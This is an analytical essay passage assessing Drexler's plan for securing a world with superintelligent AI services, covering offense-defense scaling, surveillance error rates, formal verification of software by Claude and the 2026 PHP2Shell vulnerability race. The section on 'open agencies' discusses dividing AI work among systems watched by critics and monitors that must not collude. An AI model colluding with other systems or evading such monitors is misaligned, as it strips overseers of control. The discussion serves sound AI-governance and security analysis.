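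By 2026 the gap between services and agents looked smaller than Drexler had expected, because companies were using the same general models for both. Defenders could still get the best models earlier, since a company can give a new model to security researchers before selling it, and open-weight models have recently taken several months to catch up. That may be enough time to repair a computer program, but it is too short to rebuild a country's power grid.

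Drexler also assumed "unopposed preparation", a phrase from the heading of Section 32.4. In that section he explains why a civilization with superintelligent services could devote enormous resources to defense, but not why nobody would object. A country might object to its rival's defenses because a rival protected from retaliation could attack more freely. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their own missile defenses, partly because defenses that blocked retaliation would have made a first strike more tempting.

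Drexler made a similar objection to a competing plan, in which an AI with human values takes control of the world and runs it well. He thought any attempt to take control would provoke "preemptive opposition from powerful actors". A country that tried to install his defenses by itself could provoke the same opposition.

He has since tried to show why rivals might cooperate. AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of 27 articles from his newsletter, argues that AI could make the world so much richer that fighting over shares would no longer be worth the risk. The argument assumes that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth as much as the one before. Suppose a country has half of an economy of size 1, and AI can make the economy 1,000 times larger. If the country cooperates and keeps its half, it gains

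ln(500 / 0.5) ≈ 6.9.

If it wins a race for dominance and takes 90 percent, it gains

ln(900 / 0.5) ≈ 7.5.

If losing the race would leave the country as rich as it is today, then racing is better only if the country's chance of winning is above 6.9/7.5, or about 92 percent. Drexler argues that no government can be that confident of winning, since its rivals may have secret programs and nobody knows which new methods researchers will discover.

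The calculation is persuasive about wealth, but governments also fear conquest. A government that expects its rival to race may race too, even at much worse odds, because it can't choose peaceful sharing. Leaders may also care more about being ahead than about being rich. Drexler accepts that abundance alone does not provide security. He thinks rivals would also need defenses that work and, usually, a way to check that the other side is not preparing to strike.

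### Whether defense can win

Even superintelligent planning cannot produce a defense that physics does not allow. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (useful) or gray (mixed), but the urn might hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He imagined that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to make a nuclear bomb, by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Anyone could then have destroyed a city, and no police force of the time could have stopped everyone who tried.

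Bostrom did not claim to know of such a technology. But Drexler's red teams would be looking for one, so if it exists, they would be among the first to find it. They would then have the design for a weapon with no known defense, and the greatest danger might be that someone steals it. The contests therefore need excellent security from the start, before they have produced any security improvements.

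In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They found that in several kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, growing investment first helps attackers and later helps defenders.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. Attackers can use a flaw only if they have found it and the defenders have not, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that attackers have at least one way in is

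1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers have a way in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better AI on both sides makes the program less safe until each side finds half of the flaws, and safer after that. A world with superintelligent services could be at the bottom of the table, where Drexler's optimism looks reasonable, but it would first have to pass through the middle, where the program is least safe.

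The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If they use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. The second is that every flaw a defender finds is repaired everywhere at once. If each repair has only a 90 percent chance of being installed on a particular server, the figure in the last row rises from 9 percent to 68 percent. Defenders would then gain very little by searching better but a great deal by installing repairs faster.

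### Who controls the defenses

A security system that can stop a superintelligent agent can probably also stop a strike, a protest or a revolution. Drexler described the services he wanted as "impartial", but their operators may not be. Obedient machines can free a ruler from depending on soldiers and officials (see the earlier discussion of AI-enabled coups). Such a ruler could then use the defenses to create a permanent dictatorship, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

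Bostrom faced the same problem in 2019. One remedy he considered was for everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs that the wearer was making a weapon. He recognized that this could entrench a tyranny, and he did not recommend building it at once. Drexler's surveillance is narrower in principle, because it is meant to put an upper limit on what an actor could physically do.

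The narrower aim also means surveillance produces fewer false reports. Suppose governments monitor 8 billion people, of whom 1,000 are preparing a catastrophic attack. An alarm that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly reports one innocent person in 1,000 will produce 990 correct reports and about 8 million false ones. About one report in 8,000 will be correct, and the police will have to investigate millions of innocent people. If the governments instead monitor 100,000 large factories and computing centers, the same error rate gives about 100 false reports, which inspectors could handle. This works against an agent that needs a lot of equipment, but not against somebody with a small laboratory.

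In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) proposed "structured transparency", a set of rules about who may learn what. For example, a factory could be full of sensors whose recordings nobody may watch. Software would search the recordings for a short list of dangerous activities, remove names and trade secrets from anything it found, and release a report only if several independent bodies agreed. The owners could withdraw a permission that officials had abused. Rival countries could use similar arrangements to check each other's weapons without exposing every military secret.

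This is an improvement on ordinary mass surveillance because it detects threats without revealing everything about everybody. But the sensors remain if the rules change, and a government that controls all the independent bodies, or the computers that enforce the rules, can give itself permission to watch the rest.

The defensive AI could itself be dangerous if it were a single powerful agent, so Drexler also argued for "open agencies", in which people divide a large undertaking among many systems, as organizations already do among employees. Some systems propose competing plans and others criticize them. People choose a plan, specialized systems carry out parts of it with fixed budgets and limited authority, and monitors report problems. No system needs to be completely trustworthy, so long as the critics and monitors do not collude or share blind spots. But an open agency carries out whatever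 its human leaders choose. If one faction appoints all the leaders, the defenses will serve that faction, however carefully engineers have divided the work.

Drexler conceded much of this in Section 32.6. He wrote that his brief analysis raised more questions than it could explore, including how far to entrench constitutions, how different systems of law could exist side by side, and how powerful governments might come to see a secure world as in their interest. Elsewhere in the section, he set aside "thorny, path-dependent questions" about what people want and would do, and called his account an abstract sketch. These limits are reasonable for a few pages about a distant future. But they mean that in Section 32 Drexler argues that a well-defended world could exist, and gives little reason to expect that people will build one.

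His later writing has filled only some of these gaps. Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to that writing, lists subjects on which he says little, including how concentrated the AI industry might become, which changes would come first and how such a world "might go badly off the rails". All three bear on whether defenders would have time and whom they would serve.

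### Software that nobody can hack

Drexler offered one piece of evidence in 2019 that a defense could be perfect. He wrote that practical operating systems could already provide security guarantees that were mathematically provable and "hence unhackable". He cited seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which parts of the computer.

seL4 relies on formal verification, in which engineers write an exact specification of what a program must do and then prove that the program does it. Another program checks every step of the proof. Testing, by contrast, can show only that a program works on the inputs somebody tried.

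Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because a language model that writes a false proof does no harm. The checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

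Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reported that they run to 180 million lines. That is about 900 times as long as the seL4 proof.

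The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into statements about every possible input up to a certain size, and then proved them. Where a statement was false, the attempted proof could reveal why. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its memory.

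At seL4's rate, 123 projects would have taken 2,460 person-years. That comparison exaggerates the progress, because the new proofs establish much less. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. The new ones show that certain programs built from the libraries finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A calculator that answered 5 whenever somebody entered 2 + 2 could pass. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the other limits:

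- the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls a library, and not every way of using the code;
- each input must be smaller than 64 megabytes;
- the computer is a mathematical model of a machine with a RISC-V processor running Linux, whereas most servers use other kinds of processor.

Researchers have begun to remove the last of these limits. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a complete proof for a Linux program on x86, the family of processors in most servers. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

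Faster proof-writing does not remove the need for a good specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the world around the program. If the specification for a bank's software does not cover withdrawals from closed accounts, even a perfect proof will not protect those accounts. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, similarly argues that people mean many different things by "verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs.

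"Unhackable" was therefore too strong a word even for seL4. A year before Drexler's report, researchers had revealed Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that could let a program read secrets it had no permission to see. A proof that assumes a perfect processor cannot rule out such an attack, or one in which an employee gives away a password. But a proof can rule out a whole class of attacks in advance, including ones nobody has thought of, which is valuable against an opponent more intelligent than the defender. By 2026 such proofs had become much cheaper, as Drexler had hoped.

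### The race to repair PHP

Most of the important software still has no such proof. In October 2026 this nearly led to disaster for PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. Two flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run programs on a server without a password.

The flaws were more than a decade old. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the bugs went unfixed. In 2026 a security company called Calif used AI to build working attacks. It told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and months of work on a repair followed. Cross (2026), in *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that researchers at Wiz, another security company, said the best AI models had made it substantially easier to turn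 the old bug into an attack.

The foundation released the patches on October 21, but several companies had already seen attempts to exploit the flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*. Many organizations, including the Dutch government's cybersecurity center, took their websites offline while they prepared the updates. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, pointed out that these shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had broken in. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, wrote of an exploit that "ravages servers", but Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

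Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI emphasized that AI had found the problem before attackers did. The case is good evidence for part of Drexler's plan. Researchers with advanced AI acted as a red team, built the attack themselves and gave the defenders time to prepare. AI also helped test the repairs.

Drexler's plan assumes that a civilization will spend enormous sums on its own security, but far less money was available to secure PHP. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes a two-month audit in 2024 that concentrated on the most critical parts of the code because the budget was limited. In May 2026, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a new security team, which it could afford because of a grant. One person led the team in a full-time, six-month role, according to Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*. Companies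 that depend on PHP earn vast amounts of money, but each benefits from repairs whether or not it helps pay for them.

The race between attackers and defenders also continued after the foundation published its repairs, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. AI makes this quicker, and servers whose owners are slow to update become easier targets. The red teams' findings in Drexler's contests would likewise not protect the public if the owners of old equipment ignored them.

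*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a company that sells verification, expresses the hope that proofs will eventually replace this race. That is still a long way off for software like PHP, whose code is vastly larger than seL4's 8,700 lines and has to remain compatible with millions of existing websites. But the task looks feasible now that AI can prove things about 123 libraries in one project, and a company can rewrite its most exposed software with proofs without waiting for everyone else.

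### Why biology is harder

Software gives defenders unusual advantages, none of which they have when protecting the human body. The owner of a server can install a repair within minutes, the repair can be copied for free, and a proof can cover every input because engineers know exactly how a program works.

In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorized the vaccine that December. Most of the eleven months in between went into trials and manufacturing, so better AI could hardly have shortened the process much by speeding up the design. Billions of people then waited much longer for a dose, and some refused one. A pathogen designed by a hostile agent could also spread faster, or change to avoid a vaccine.

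The pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe found in software may not hold in biology either. A program has a limited number of flaws, and each repair permanently removes one, but there are enormously many possible pathogens, and a vaccine against one may not work against the next. Two sides that both get better at biology may therefore stay in the dangerous middle of the table for a very long time.

The best biological defenses work without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming, which makes them more like proofs than patches. Filters and ultraviolet lamps can clean the air in buildings, and good masks protect essential workers against almost any airborne pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences, which also takes advantage of the attacker's need for materials. The trials of novices in laboratories suggest that such practical obstacles still matter a great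 deal, though a superintelligent agent with its own equipment would overcome them much more easily.

These measures are well understood, and AI services could make them cheaper, but people have to install them before an attack. This requirement is awkward for one of Drexler's later ideas. In December 2024, he argued in *AI Prospects* that governments should prepare to pivot to a new strategy. His more recent summary describes a "late pivot", in which officials quietly plan for cooperation and defense while their leaders continue to compete, so that the plans are ready when the leaders lose confidence in the race.

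The idea is politically realistic because it does not require today's leaders to agree to anything, but it gives up much of the early deployment that the 2019 plan called for. Drexler expects AI to make defensive equipment quickly enough to compensate. That may be right for software, where a government that changes its mind late could have AI write proofs for its most important systems within months. But the government would still have to put filters in every school and hospital, and masks in every ambulance, before the first person fell ill.
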